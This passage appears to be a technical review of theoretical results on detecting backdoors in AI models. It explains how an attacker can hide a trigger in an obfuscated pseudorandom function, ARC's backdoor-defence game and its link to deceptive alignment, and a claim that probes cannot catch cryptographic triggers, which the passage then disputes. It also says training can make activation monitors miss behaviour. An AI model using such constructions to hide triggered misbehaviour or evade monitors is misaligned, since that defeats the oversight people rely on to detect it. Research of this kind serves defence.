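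An efficient defender can't do meaningfully better than guessing in the worst case for general polynomial-size circuits, which can represent roughly any computation that runs in a reasonable time. This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a scrambled version came from.

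The attacker starts with a scrambled pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. After learning the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key, removing the information needed to calculate the answer on the trigger but leaving every other answer intact. The attacker then inserts the wrong answer for the trigger and scrambles the new program. The defender can read all the code but can't tell whether the answer on a suspicious input is right, because both possible answers look equally plausible without the original key.

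A defender with the original key could calculate the correct answer and spot the backdoor. Jacob Hilton of ARC concludes that studying the training data and watching the model during training may help, in case the backdoor is visible as it forms. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but they think a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

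They gave the defender an input because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had constructed undetectable backdoors in 2022. A run-time defender has to judge only that input, rather than rule out a bad one among all $2^n$ possible inputs as an unaided auditor must.

The game is an imperfect model of deceptive alignment. Its attacker needs a method that works for a randomly chosen trigger, but nobody chooses the trigger when a model becomes deceptive on its own. Christiano and colleagues also find learning-based defences unsatisfying against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

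### Do cryptographic triggers defeat probes?

Haralambiev claims a stricter limit for probes. Let $F_k$ be a pseudorandom function with secret key $k$, and suppose that a model misbehaves on the inputs

$$T_k=\{x:g(x,F_k(x))=1\},$$

where $g$ is a simple rule such as "the first bit of $F_k(x)$ is 1". Haralambiev proves that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict which new inputs belong to $T_k$ meaningfully better than by guessing. If one could, somebody could use it to distinguish $F_k$ from a truly random function, which would break the cryptography.

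Haralambiev then applies this to probes. A model computes its activations efficiently and a probe processes them efficiently, so the two together form an efficient algorithm. Haralambiev therefore claims that no probe on such a model can have accuracy more than negligibly above 50%.

This doesn't follow, because the theorem applies to somebody without the key, whereas the model uses the key to compute its activations. Its behavior depends on $g(x,F_k(x))$, so it has to compute that value. Suppose that it stores the result as one number in the residual stream, 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that read this number would always be right, and ordinary training on labelled examples could easily find such a probe. The cryptography would remain secure, since somebody without the key couldn't calculate those activations.

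The theorem requires predicting whether the model will misbehave on a new input without running the model on it. Anyone allowed to run the model could just check. A probe reads activations from a run on that same input, so it has access that the theorem doesn't allow.

Haralambiev partly acknowledges the gap in an appendix, which treats the model's internal computation of $F_k$ as a black box and assumes that how it works can't be read from the weights. Haralambiev only conjectures that the argument extends to a defender who can see inside the model. Extending it would require something like the obfuscation in the defence game. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to rationalise its behaviour may produce such obfuscation, but the experiments used a simple trigger (questions about weight) and didn't test this.

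The example also makes a poor hidden goal, because a rule based on something like the first bit makes the model misbehave on half of all inputs. Five random prompts would have a 97% chance of exposing it. An attacker could make the trigger rarer by requiring the first 20 bits to be 1, which is true of about one input in a million. But then a detector that never raised an alarm would be almost perfectly accurate, so the 50% limit would no longer mean much.

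The theorem does apply to a filter that sees only the input text. Such a filter couldn't predict a pseudorandom trigger, however many labelled examples it learned from, while a probe might still read the result of the model's trigger check from its activations. But probes can fail for reasons unrelated to cryptography, and training can make activation monitors miss a model's behaviour.
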